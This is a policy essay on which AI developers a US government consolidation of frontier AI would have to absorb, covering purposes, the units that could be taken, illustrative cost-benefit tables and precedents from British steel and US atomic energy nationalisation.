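# Which AI developers a national consolidation would have to take over

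## What a national AI consolidation is, and why it needs a boundary

A national AI consolidation would bring a country's most advanced AI development into one project under government ownership or control. In the United States, private companies now do nearly all of that work. They raise the money, secure the computer chips, train the models and choose when to release them. A single body answerable to the state would instead make those choices, after buying the companies, seizing them or forcing them to merge. The idea is usually tied to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every cognitive area, and to the worry that such a system would be too important to national security to leave to competing firms.

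A national consolidation would need a boundary, meaning a rule for which developers to absorb and which to leave out. Absorbing a developer means bringing it, or the part of it that trains models, into the government project. The obvious candidates are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day, but it is unclear how close to that level a developer must be to count.

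A badly drawn boundary can leave out a developer that the consolidation needed to include, and that developer can go on building what the government meant to hold in one place. It can also take in a developer needlessly, which then loses its independence for nothing. Vague boundaries are less of a problem in ordinary regulation, where mistakes are easier to reverse. A firm wrongly required to file a safety report loses some staff time, and the agency can exempt it the next year, but a firm wrongly absorbed into a government project may have no staff or customers to go back to.

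### What the proposals would do

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularize the idea with *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. He forecast that the US government would start some form of AGI project by about 2027 or 2028, once officials grasped what the technology could do. He expected the leading AI labs to agree, more or less voluntarily, to join a venture with the big cloud-computing companies and the government, rather than be literally seized. The core researchers would move to a secure site. He compared this arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. He gave no test for which labs count as leading.

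The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for something similar that November. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission proposed multiyear contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others", and top priority for the project in the defence supply system. The phrase "and others" leaves unclear which companies the program would include. Relying on contracts adds to the uncertainty, because a company can sign one and keep its own models, staff and other customers. The program might therefore turn out to be a consolidation or just a very large procurement budget.

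Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralising would be wise. She supposes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development and asks how to make such a project less dangerous. Her answers include a board of technical experts with binding authority over new training runs, halts at risk thresholds that the project sets in advance, and protected channels through which staff can report alarming model behaviour. The government would first have to choose which companies to include, a question she addresses only indirectly, in a footnote on the Defense Production Act. Under this 1950 statute, the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that if the government used those powers to claim the necessary computing resources, nobody outside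 the project could carry out a frontier training run. The result would resemble nationalisation without any transfer of ownership. She adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Under that plan, nobody would have to list the developers. The supply of chips would determine the boundary, so a developer that could work on a small cluster would stay outside it, however capable its models were.

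In their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over both companies as they fail if investors conclude that neither can ever earn a return. Both had filed in June to sell shares to the public. The government would split each company in two. The part that invents new models would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The part that runs the data centres would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges.

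Financial collapse is a strange condition for taking over a lab if the worry is dangerous technology. Google and Meta can fund their AI work from advertising, so their labs might never meet that condition, whatever they built. This does not seem to trouble Schneier and Sanders, who expect that there may be "remaining private labs" able to pay researchers more than the civil service does, and who call the pursuit of AGI fanciful. They want AI as a public good, which two public agencies might supply perfectly well while Google stayed private. Aschenbrenner's project would be much harder to carry out if Google stayed out of it.

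Other proposals target the whole industry. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay in the hands of oligarchs. "The AI companies" might mean a handful of well-known ones or thousands.

### How developers make a model, and who they are

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights, which an algorithm finds during training. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the staff, data or money needed to train it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that companies may be unable to keep weights from well-resourced states without government help. Protecting the weights is one of the most common reasons people give for wanting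 a government project.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, often with images and code, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after each batch to make the predictions slightly better. A frontier pre-training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then adjusts those weights further using narrower material, such as examples of good answers, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and mathematics or programming problems that a computer can mark. This stage teaches the model to follow instructions, and much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from it.

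Inference means running a trained model with its weights fixed. A single answer takes little computation, but a popular service produces a great many of them, and a model can often do better on a hard problem if its operator uses more computation per answer. Inference and training use much the same chips, so a company that built a data centre to answer customers' questions could use at least part of it to train a new model.

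Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the training speed of a top Nvidia chip from 2023, would take over 3,000 years to perform that many. A hundred thousand such chips would take about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

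Different companies can carry out different stages, which makes a boundary harder to draw. A firm can download another developer's published weights and do only the post-training, for a small fraction of what the original model cost. A cloud company may train no models itself but own the machines on which a frontier developer trains all of its models.

OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides make and sell AI models. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon train advanced models and also run other large businesses. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Nvidia makes the chips that most of the others depend on and also trains models. Some developers build specialised models for a single domain, such as proteins or robot control, rather than the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Universities and nonprofit institutes train models too, mostly much smaller ones.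 Nearly all of these groups include developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A government could take over such a developer but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

### One project or several

Whether a merger would be wise is a separate question from where its boundary should lie, but the arguments about the first affect the second. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the arguments on both sides. A single project would end the race between Western companies, which can tempt developers to neglect safety. Spies would have fewer security systems to attack, and the government would help defend the one that remained. Pooled chips might also lengthen the American lead over China, leaving time to slow down at the most dangerous point. Forethought offers a counterargument to each. Regulation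 could calm a race between separate companies, which sometimes also compete to look responsible; a single project would draw heavier attacks, perhaps earlier; and China might centralise in response while bureaucracy slowed the Americans. The argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct, it would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world, and it would grow too close to the government for either to check the other, which makes a coup easier. Forethought's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", though it holds this view very loosely.

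The effects of consolidation depend on how many projects remain, and the boundary determines whether there is only one. If a developer left outside keeps pace with the government project, the domestic race continues and there is a second set of weights to guard. By Forethought's reasoning, that developer would also do some good, since it could notice misconduct and sell access that the project withheld. The case for absorbing a developer that was never near the frontier is much weaker, because doing so barely reduces racing and leaves fewer independent experts who could tell whether the project was behaving badly.

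### Where US policy stood in December 2026

Congress has passed no law to consolidate AI development. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, judged the United States "not close to formal nationalization" and expected pressure to build in stages. Reporting duties and government testing of models would come first, then a government say over some training runs and releases, then classified development and priority claims on capacity. An outright takeover would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. The closest legislative reference is in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning.

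Politicians have talked far more about shares. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that on 5 June Trump said the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI firms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake. By July he was proposing that leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds 5 per cent, according to a Financial Times story cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that was already under way.

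CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank whose analyst says the government acquired the stakes without congressional approval. In December, Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia, though he had told an interviewer in November that he worried about the legal issues. A minority stake falls far short of consolidation. The government owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, for example, but Intel still runs its own business.

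The Super Intelligence Force, named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", is the body that would most plausibly look into anything further. Trump named its leaders on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described it as a task force that would reach out to AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that it had no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government. Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of federal personnel. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, officials cited by the Wall Street Journal said that the force would leave industry as the main manager of AI risk. The force's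 charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents under existing authorities.

The force must report to Trump within 120 days. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, but not ownership. The charter reportedly also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Counting from 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027, though the charter allows an extension. No report had come out by 4 December. On 3 December, members of the force met the six companies that signed September's voluntary White House Accord and agreed dates for steps such as hiring outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration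 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Justice Department has a separate Super Intelligence task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

The companies themselves are asking for binding rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government authority to block training runs or releases, and Altman argued for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. Sacks answered that big labs with a single family of models could afford Amodei's audits and evaluators, but that the rules would not work "at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now build. Safety advocates reply that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone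 can download and alter. This dispute is already about where to draw a boundary, though so far only the cost of compliance is at stake.

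## Deciding what the boundary is for

People who want the government to consolidate AI development can list very different companies because they want it for different reasons. Adam Thierer, who opposes the idea, complains in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every powerful new technology attracts the same case for political control, on grounds such as safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing. Each of these grounds calls for a different set of developers.

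### Four purposes, four lists

A government that wants to end the race between domestic developers has to include every developer whose progress pushes the others to move faster. In late 2026 that would certainly mean OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and probably xAI and Meta. Protein-modeling companies and university laboratories years behind the frontier can stay out, because their progress doesn't put that pressure on the leading developers. The list would change, though. Once the project had absorbed the leaders, the best developer outside it would become the private front-runner and could recruit researchers who declined to join. Forethought notes that teams within a single project could also compete with one another, so some racing might continue inside it.

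If the goal is to protect weights from theft, the list should include every organization that holds weights worth stealing. That includes a small developer whose model could help design a pathogen, even if it competes with nobody, and perhaps a cloud company that stores a frontier developer's weights. It excludes open-weight developers, at least for models they have already published, because anyone can download those. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a national project may be the most secure kind, because it can impose strict personnel, physical and cybersecurity standards, and that a corporate project is less secure. But Forethought points out that the government could provide strong security to separate companies, or require it of them, which would remove much of the reason to absorb any of them. Forethought also warns that people and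 buildings are targets too, so a project that grew larger than the separate companies combined would give spies more to attack.

If the goal is military access, the list of developers to take over is at its shortest, and possibly empty. The armed forces want to use the best models, and it does them little harm if a rival lab builds a better one, provided that lab will also sell to them. A contract is enough for a willing developer, and the government can use the Defense Production Act to compel contracts with an unwilling one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned early in 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, that he could invoke the act. Taking over a developer would be a last resort, for one that has something the military cannot get elsewhere and still refuses to provide it. That developer might well make drone software and have no general-purpose model.

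A boundary drawn to share profits produces the longest list. Senator Sanders's bill, introduced in June, would take half the stock of the companies it covers. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, it covers companies with gross receipts above $200 million from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" includes only models trained with computing power above a threshold that the Commerce secretary would adjust each year. The list could therefore include the owner of a large AI data centre who has never trained a model, but would leave out a lab that has a dangerous model and no customers.

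Receipts are not profits, either. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* described OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making, so a list of companies with profits to share would have left out two obvious candidates for any project meant to end the race. Taking stock gets round this, because shares have value as long as investors expect profits later. It is doubtful, though, that sharing the proceeds requires anyone to be inside a government project. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suggest taxing energy instead, which would raise money and leave the owners in place. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

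A law that named all four purposes would have to cover the developers on all four lists, which together include most of the industry. The purposes also conflict. A project meant to earn money for the public should sell its models as widely as it can, while one meant to guard weights should give very few people access to them. Whoever drafts the boundary has to say which purpose takes priority.

### What exactly the government takes

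"Absorb Google" could mean taking over the whole company, its model-training division, one of that division's activities, its chips, or its staff. The choice affects both the cost of a takeover and its chance of success.

For OpenAI or Anthropic, taking the whole company would not be very different from taking only the training division, though even there the sales staff contribute little to a race. For a mixed company, which also runs other large businesses, taking everything would bring in products unrelated to the purpose, a problem discussed in its own section below. The usual answer is to split the company first, as Schneier and Sanders would do even with OpenAI and Anthropic. The senator's bill goes further. Leddy reports that it would require structural separation within 90 days, meaning the AI business could not own or lend to the non-AI businesses, or share officers or directors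 with them. That is very little time to separate a division whose models already run inside the company's other products.

Taking the chips would reach even developers that nobody thought to list, since none of them can train a large model without chips. But developers also use these chips to answer customers' questions, so the government would have to either keep that service running or cut off everyone who relied on it. The government also wouldn't gain the model weights. A developer that lost its data centres would still have the weights, and a spy could still steal them, so taking the chips is a sensible way to end a race but a poor way to prevent theft.

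Staff are the hardest unit to take, because they can quit. A government could buy every share in a lab and still lose the lab's best researchers to a developer outside the boundary, which would then matter much more than before. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives this as one reason for the US to share a project with allies, since the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a purely national one. The government could instead outbid private employers, which would be expensive, or restrict where researchers may work next, which would be much harsher on them than buying their employer's shares.

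### One project that alone may pre-train

A government could also take over just pre-training and leave the rest of each company alone. Forethought's 2024 essay suggests a project that does only pre-training and safety testing, and that must give private companies access to models close to its best. A comment under the essay describes a version in which only one project may increase the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) used in pre-training. The project would also check its models for catastrophic risks and do any post-training needed for this work, such as turning a model into an agent that helps with AI research. Close monitoring would stop it from doing anything else. More than five private companies would then fine-tune the models (adapt them to a particular use with further training), build products on them, sell access and check the safety of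 each use.

This would make the takeover much smaller. OpenAI would lose its pre-training teams but keep ChatGPT. Because other companies would do the selling, the project could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend the profits on lobbying. It would also have no Western rival pushing it to hurry.

It would also let much of the race continue, because the private companies would compete at post-training. Those companies would need access to the models. If the project handed over the weights, thieves would have more than five new places to steal them from. If it kept the weights and let companies work through its own servers, it could watch what they did and cut any of them off. The project would also hold the research agents, which might be the most powerful systems. The comment acknowledges that more work is needed to see whether anyone could limit such a project's power. Forethought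 is doubtful too, because market mechanisms and checks of this kind would be policies, and a government can reverse a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

Officials would still have to draw a boundary, but they would be deciding when further training of an existing model amounts to pre-training a new one, rather than which companies to include.

### Two kinds of mistake, and a rule for weighing them

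Even after a government has settled on a purpose and a unit, it can leave out a developer it needed for that purpose (a missed developer) or take over one it didn't need (a needlessly absorbed developer). The same company can be either, depending on the purpose. Absorbing a successful robot maker is needless if the aim was to end a race between chatbot makers, but leaving it out is a miss if the aim was to share profits. Widening the boundary makes misses rarer and needless absorptions more common.

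A simple rule for weighing one mistake against the other is to absorb a developer when the chance that it causes the harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of absorbing it. Here "the harm" means whatever the consolidation exists to prevent. The cost includes disrupted products, departing staff and the loss of an independent lab that might have noticed the project's mistakes. The table applies the rule to three developers. **Every number in it is invented.**

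| Invented developer | Chance of causing the harm | Size of the harm | Chance × harm | Cost of absorbing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 10% | $5,000 billion | $500 billion | $300 billion | Absorb |
| General-purpose developer a year behind | 2% | $5,000 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion | Leave out |
| Protein-model company | 0.1% | $2,000 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | Leave out |

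In the middle row, raising the developer's chance of causing the harm from 2 to 4 per cent would bring the product to $200 billion, and the rule would then require absorbing the developer. Nobody can tell a 2 per cent chance from a 4 per cent chance for an event that has never happened. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. That is one executive's judgement about AI in general, and there is no agreed way to divide it among developers.

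The chances also depend on one another. If a rival would cause the same harm a month later, absorbing only the first developer prevents very little. Another comment under Forethought's essay compares each AGI project to a draw from an urn of good and bad AIs, where a single bad draw could be catastrophic. Suppose each project independently has a 5 per cent chance of a bad draw, which is another invented number. With five projects, the chance of at least one bad draw is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Merging two of them lowers it to about 19 per cent, and merging all five lowers it to 5 per cent. On this view, every absorption helps a little, even if the developers were never racing.

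Another commenter replies with the opposite argument, that one good project might save the rest, for instance by finding a reliable way to make AI systems do what people intend and then sharing it. Absorbing that developer would lose that chance. The two mainly disagree about whether a safe AI could protect people from a dangerous one that arrives a few months later. The first commenter thinks mostly not, because destroying is easier than defending. If that is right, missing a developer is a much worse mistake than absorbing one needlessly, but if it is wrong, needless absorptions do more harm than they appear to.

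The size of the harm is no easier to settle. A stolen model might cause a few billion dollars of fraud or help start a pandemic. If the list of harms includes human extinction, someone has to assign it a dollar value, and if that value is high enough, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs the cost of a takeover. The rule would then require taking over every university department with a computing cluster. To be usable, the rule needs either a maximum value for the harm or a minimum probability below which officials ignore the risk.

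A subtler problem is that the rule treats an absorbed developer as harmless. The developer's staff and chips would go into a government project that could itself have an accident or lose its weights. The first column should instead hold the amount by which absorption lowers the chance, which might be close to zero for some developers.

Cost is easier to estimate, but it changes quickly. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) gave Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion in June. By October, Common Dreams was citing plans to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. The invented costs leave out the purchase price because it passes from taxpayers to shareholders and so is not a loss to the country as a whole, but Congress would still have to fund it.

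### Absorb, license, monitor or leave alone

The government has at least two options between absorbing a developer and ignoring it. It can license the developer, requiring it to get permission to train or release certain models and to meet conditions to keep that permission. Or it can monitor the developer, requiring reports and inspections but having no power to veto its decisions. Amodei's November proposals, as Ya Libnan describes them, include both. Risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the labs are monitoring. A government power to block training runs or releases is licensing, and so in effect is his suggested pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

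The simple rule compares absorbing a developer only with doing nothing, so these options change the calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that licensing the frontier lab would cost $30 billion and cut its chance of causing the harm from 10 per cent to 2.5. The remaining expected harm would be $125 billion, making the total $155 billion, well below the $300 billion for absorbing the lab and the $500 billion for leaving it alone. If the licence cut the chance only to 6 per cent, the total would be $330 billion and absorption would be better. For the developers that matter most, much therefore depends on how well a licence works, which nobody has yet tested on frontier AI.

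A graded scheme reduces the expected loss from mistakes near the boundary. Suppose the developer a year behind has a 6 per cent chance of causing the harm, three times the official estimate. Under an all-or-nothing boundary, the government leaves it alone and faces an expected harm of $300 billion. If the government instead spent $15 billion on licensing the developer and cut the chance by three-quarters, the licensing cost and remaining expected harm would total $90 billion. Monitoring also produces evidence, so officials can move a developer up or down a grade before much has gone wrong. Britain's nationalisation of steel paired takeover with licences for smaller producers, as the next section explains. However, a graded scheme needs a separate test for each grade and creates more paperwork for companies that Sacks already thinks cannot afford it.

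The government would also be in an awkward position, because it would own one developer and decide whether its competitors may train. A project manager who wanted to stay ahead would have an obvious reason to want a rival's licence delayed. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes on the senator's bill, argues that a government with a stake in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates them.

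A graded scheme does not create a true monopoly. Licensed developers keep their weights, their researchers and their reasons to hurry, so they would still race to some extent. That matters little for military access or profit-sharing, but it can defeat a project meant to have no rivals. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a successful national project is expected to prevent unauthorised development, for instance by absorbing friendly projects and blocking adversaries. Forethought's 2026 note argues for at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, because a developer without rivals would be free to pause, and even a few months could be hugely valuable.

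However, the same note's draft treaty would license outsiders to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and its inspectors could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project would keep a monopoly on the capability it most feared in other hands, while others could train large models for other purposes. This is probably as close as a graded scheme can get to a monopoly, and it depends on inspectors being able to tell during training what a model will be able to do.

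## How earlier state takeovers drew the line

No government has taken over an AI industry, but governments have taken over parts of other industries and left the rest private. Britain has done this with steel three times, under Acts of 1949, 1967 and 2026, drawing a different boundary each time. In 1946 the United States did something similar with atomic energy, but Congress defined the boundary by activity instead of by company.

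### Steel in 1949: a tonnage limit and a list of names

The Labour government's first steel bill, introduced in 1948, used two schedules to define which companies the state would take over. The Second Schedule set a yearly output for each of several activities, including 20,000 tons for pig iron, steel and hot-rolled products. The Third Schedule named the companies that, in the minister's opinion, met the conditions for takeover. Under UK Parliament's *Iron and Steel Act 1949* (1949), a new Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain would receive those companies' shares and other securities.

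Many steelmakers also ran other businesses, and taking shares meant that the state didn't have to separate the steelworks first. But it also meant that the state acquired everything else these companies owned. Commercial Motor's *The Policy of Steal*, a hostile trade-press article from 1948, reported Sir John Anderson's warning to the Commons that the state would gain a foothold in over 100 industries, including printing machinery and locomotives. The government did leave out motor manufacturers, even those that processed steel.

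According to Grace's Guide's *Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain*, the number of companies to be taken over fell from 107 in the bill to 92 by the time the shares changed hands on 15 February 1951. The corporation received 78 companies directly, another 12 came with their parent companies, and the government acquired the last two by separate notice.

About 2,000 smaller firms stayed private, but private firms needed a licence to enter the industry or stay in it, and the minister could limit the licence's length and tonnage. In a debate recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official report, an opposition member called this perhaps the most criticised of all restrictive practices. The opposition also complained that the state corporation would advise on licences for firms it competed with.

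On 3 May 1949, the Conservatives tried to raise the tonnage limit from 20,000 to 50,000. According to Hansard (1949), Reginald Manningham-Buller asked on what principle the government had chosen 20,000. George Strauss, the Minister of Supply, replied that of course it was arbitrary, and that 50,000 would be too. He wanted both the major companies at the core of the industry and the firms on its fringe, because together they would form a whole that one corporation could run and reorganise. A limit of 50,000 would leave out too many of them.

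Ivor Thomas, another opponent of the bill, argued that the figure need not be arbitrary, because there must be some output at which smelting iron ore or making steel ingots becomes worthwhile. He did not know what that output was but was sure it was more than 20,000 tons, so he thought the firms left in private hands would be too small to compete with the state. David Renton added that competition from larger private firms would push the corporation to perform well. When a Labour member answered that some of the most efficient smelting plants produced less than 20,000 tons, Renton got him to admit that the same was true below 50,000. Renton also noted that the minister had never said how many firms, or how much output, lay between 20,000 and 50,000 tons. The House rejected the change.

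Thomas had the better argument. A threshold stops being arbitrary once somebody says what it is for and shows how the measured quantity bears on that purpose. But the purpose also determines whether leaving outsiders too small to compete is a defect, as Thomas thought. It was one for a government that wanted competition. A government that consolidated AI to end a race would want outsiders that small, and would set its threshold low for that reason.

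Owners had more than two years between the bill and the takeover, which was enough time to move a steelworks into a company that was not on the list. Clause 20 therefore let the minister take over the buyer as well, by serving notice on it at any time up to three months after the general date of transfer. According to Hansard (1949), Strauss warned that without the clause there would be "a serious risk of a leakage" of assets. The clause applied retroactively from the day the government published the bill, on the ground that everybody had notice from then on. Oliver Lyttelton, for the Conservatives, objected that a company might break the rules before it knew that they applied to it, and said the bill should name any company that was certain to be taken. Strauss insisted that there was no uncertainty.

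Clause 22 went further and banned the transfer of steelworks without the minister's approval. A forbidden sale would be void, and a tribunal could order participants, including company directors, to compensate the corporation for any damage. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1949) shows the opposition trying to exempt directors who had voted against a sale or never knew of it. The Solicitor-General conceded that even someone who bought the property later might technically be liable, but thought no tribunal would penalise an innocent buyer.

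An approved transfer let the state take the iron and steel assets of Brown Bayley's Steel Works without the rest of the business, and the owners did the splitting. With the minister's agreement, the company moved those assets into a separate company, Brown Bayley Steels. The minister then took the old company off the takeover list and served notice on the new one, as Hansard (1951) records. Hansard also records that on 25 November 1949, a day after the Act became law, the minister removed Johnson's Iron and Steel from the list because an investigation had found that it did not qualify. Officials would likely make similar mistakes under a test of what AI models can do, since they made this one when the test was tons of steel.

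Grace's Guide records that an Act of 1953 set up an agency to sell the companies back to private owners. The agency had sold all but one by the time it closed in 1967, when another Labour government was starting to nationalise again.

### Steel in 1967: a line to fit fourteen companies

Richard Marsh, the Minister of Power, wanted a few very large steel producers. He told the Commons in July 1966 that 22 companies outside the communist countries were already bigger than any in Britain (Hansard, 1966). He could therefore set the limit at 475,000 tons of steel in a prescribed period, almost 24 times Strauss's figure. As in 1949, a schedule to the bill named the companies.

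The state took over a company that was not a subsidiary if it produced the threshold amount itself. It took over a whole holding company (one that mainly owns other companies) if the company had no more than fifty subsidiaries and they reached the threshold between them. If the holding company had more than fifty, the state took only the subsidiaries that reached the threshold alone. This was a rough way of separating steel groups from conglomerates that happened to own a steelmaker. For example, the engineering group Guest Keen and Nettlefolds stayed private, while Science Museum Group's *British Steel Corporation* includes G.K.N. Steel among its 14 companies.

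One of the 14 companies, Richard Thomas & Baldwins, already belonged to the state. Together the 14 had over 90 per cent of Britain's capacity in the main iron and steel products, and according to the company history *British Steel plc* they employed 268,500 people. Nearly 200 companies stayed private. They kept about half the capacity for re-rolling, which means reshaping steel made by others. According to Tata Steel's *History of British Steel*, they also kept half the specialised steel production. Marsh thought that taking over many small companies as well would only distract the new corporation. He kept a power over the private firms' investment in basic iron and steelmaking, and expected the corporation to buy some re-rollers by agreement.

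The opposition said the government had chosen the companies first and then written a test to fit them. Sir John Hobson, a Conservative lawyer, had looked at the 28 month-ends that the bill could have used to fix the production period. He said only three put all the listed companies above 475,000 tons and everyone else below. One excluded company had reached 97.5 per cent of the limit, about 12,000 tons short. One conglomerate was left out only because 14 of its fifty-odd subsidiaries were dormant, and the test counted dormant companies.

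Hobson was asking the Speaker to treat the measure as a hybrid bill, one that singles out particular private interests within a class, which would have let the companies defend themselves separately before Parliament. The Speaker refused. He said he had to consider only whether the government's criteria were relevant to the subject, not why it had chosen them, and output was plainly relevant to steel. He added that any line would have looked anomalous to somebody. Marsh then apologised to the House, saying that if he had known how much trouble the exclusions would cause, he could have "included the lot".

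The ruling settled whether the bill could go ahead, but Hobson's complaint was still reasonable. If ministers choose the companies first, the published test doesn't explain the choice, and a company just outside the line can't tell from the test why it was left out or whether it will be left out next time.

### Steel in 2026: a wide power and one company

The most recent British takeover used no threshold. The government nationalised British Steel in July to protect the country's steelmaking capacity, after the company's Chinese owners had moved to shut its blast furnaces (Fortune, 2026). Ministers had asked Parliament for power over any "steel undertaking", subject to a public interest test. The definition closely followed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (UK Parliament, 2025), which covers any business that "consists of or includes" steelmaking.

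The government has so far used UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* on one company, British Steel Limited. Both sets of regulations under the Act concern the transfer of that company's property. The Act's definition also covers the other steel businesses, which have stayed private.

The opposition in the House of Lords worried that the bill could reach companies with little business in steel. In the debate republished by Westminster Brief, Lord Sharpe proposed to cover only businesses that were "predominantly" in steel. He said that when an MP asked whether the bill would catch a company with 1 per cent of its operations in steel, the minister in the Commons had not ruled it out. The government replied that nobody could say whether to measure "predominantly" by turnover, assets, employees, production or profit, and that a group could arrange its corporate structure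 to escape whichever measure was chosen. It added that ministers had no plans to acquire any company but British Steel, and that the power to acquire companies would lapse after two years. Lord Sharpe answered that a statement of intent was not a limit written into the bill, but he withdrew his amendment.

The government was right that "including" is easier to apply than "predominantly", since it requires no measuring, but it also leaves companies unsure whether they will be taken over. A Conservative MP quoted in another Westminster Brief debate said that the government's own impact assessment listed reduced investment in the sector as a possible effect. An American law in this style, covering any business that trains AI models, would largely leave the president to decide which developers to take over, and investors would have to guess which ones.

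### Atomic energy in 1946: dangerous and safe work

American officials approached atomic energy by asking which kinds of work could lead to a bomb. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson published a plan for international control, written by consultants under David Lilienthal. The Acheson-Lilienthal report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of a bomb-maker's three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. The dangerous activities therefore included uranium mining, enrichment, running reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. The safe ones included running small research reactors and using radioactive tracers in medicine.

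The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority do all the dangerous nuclear work itself and license countries to do the safe work. Its consultants did not think inspectors could police national enrichment plants that every country had promised to use peacefully, because an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. If only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, anyone else's enrichment plant would be a warning in itself.

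The plan's weak point was that the consultants also counted some power reactors as safe if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which contains other isotopes that make it harder to use in a bomb. This protection was weaker than it sounded, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with plutonium of the grade that power reactors produce. The plan never took effect. The Soviet Union would not accept a revised version presented to the United Nations in June 1946.

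The U.S. Congress used a similar division at home in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which made a new Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of all facilities for producing fissionable material. The Act defined this material as plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the commission found could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. It exempted facilities that were useful for research and that, in the commission's opinion, lacked a "potential production rate" high enough to yield a bomb's worth of material "within a reasonable period of time". A university could therefore own a small reactor if producing enough material for a bomb with it would take too long.

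The test in the Act was what a facility could produce, so an owner could not avoid a takeover by running a large plant slowly. The wording also refers to what "the operator of such facilities" could make, which suggests, though not explicitly, that one operator's several small reactors would count together. Congress did not define "reasonable" and left that judgement to the commission.

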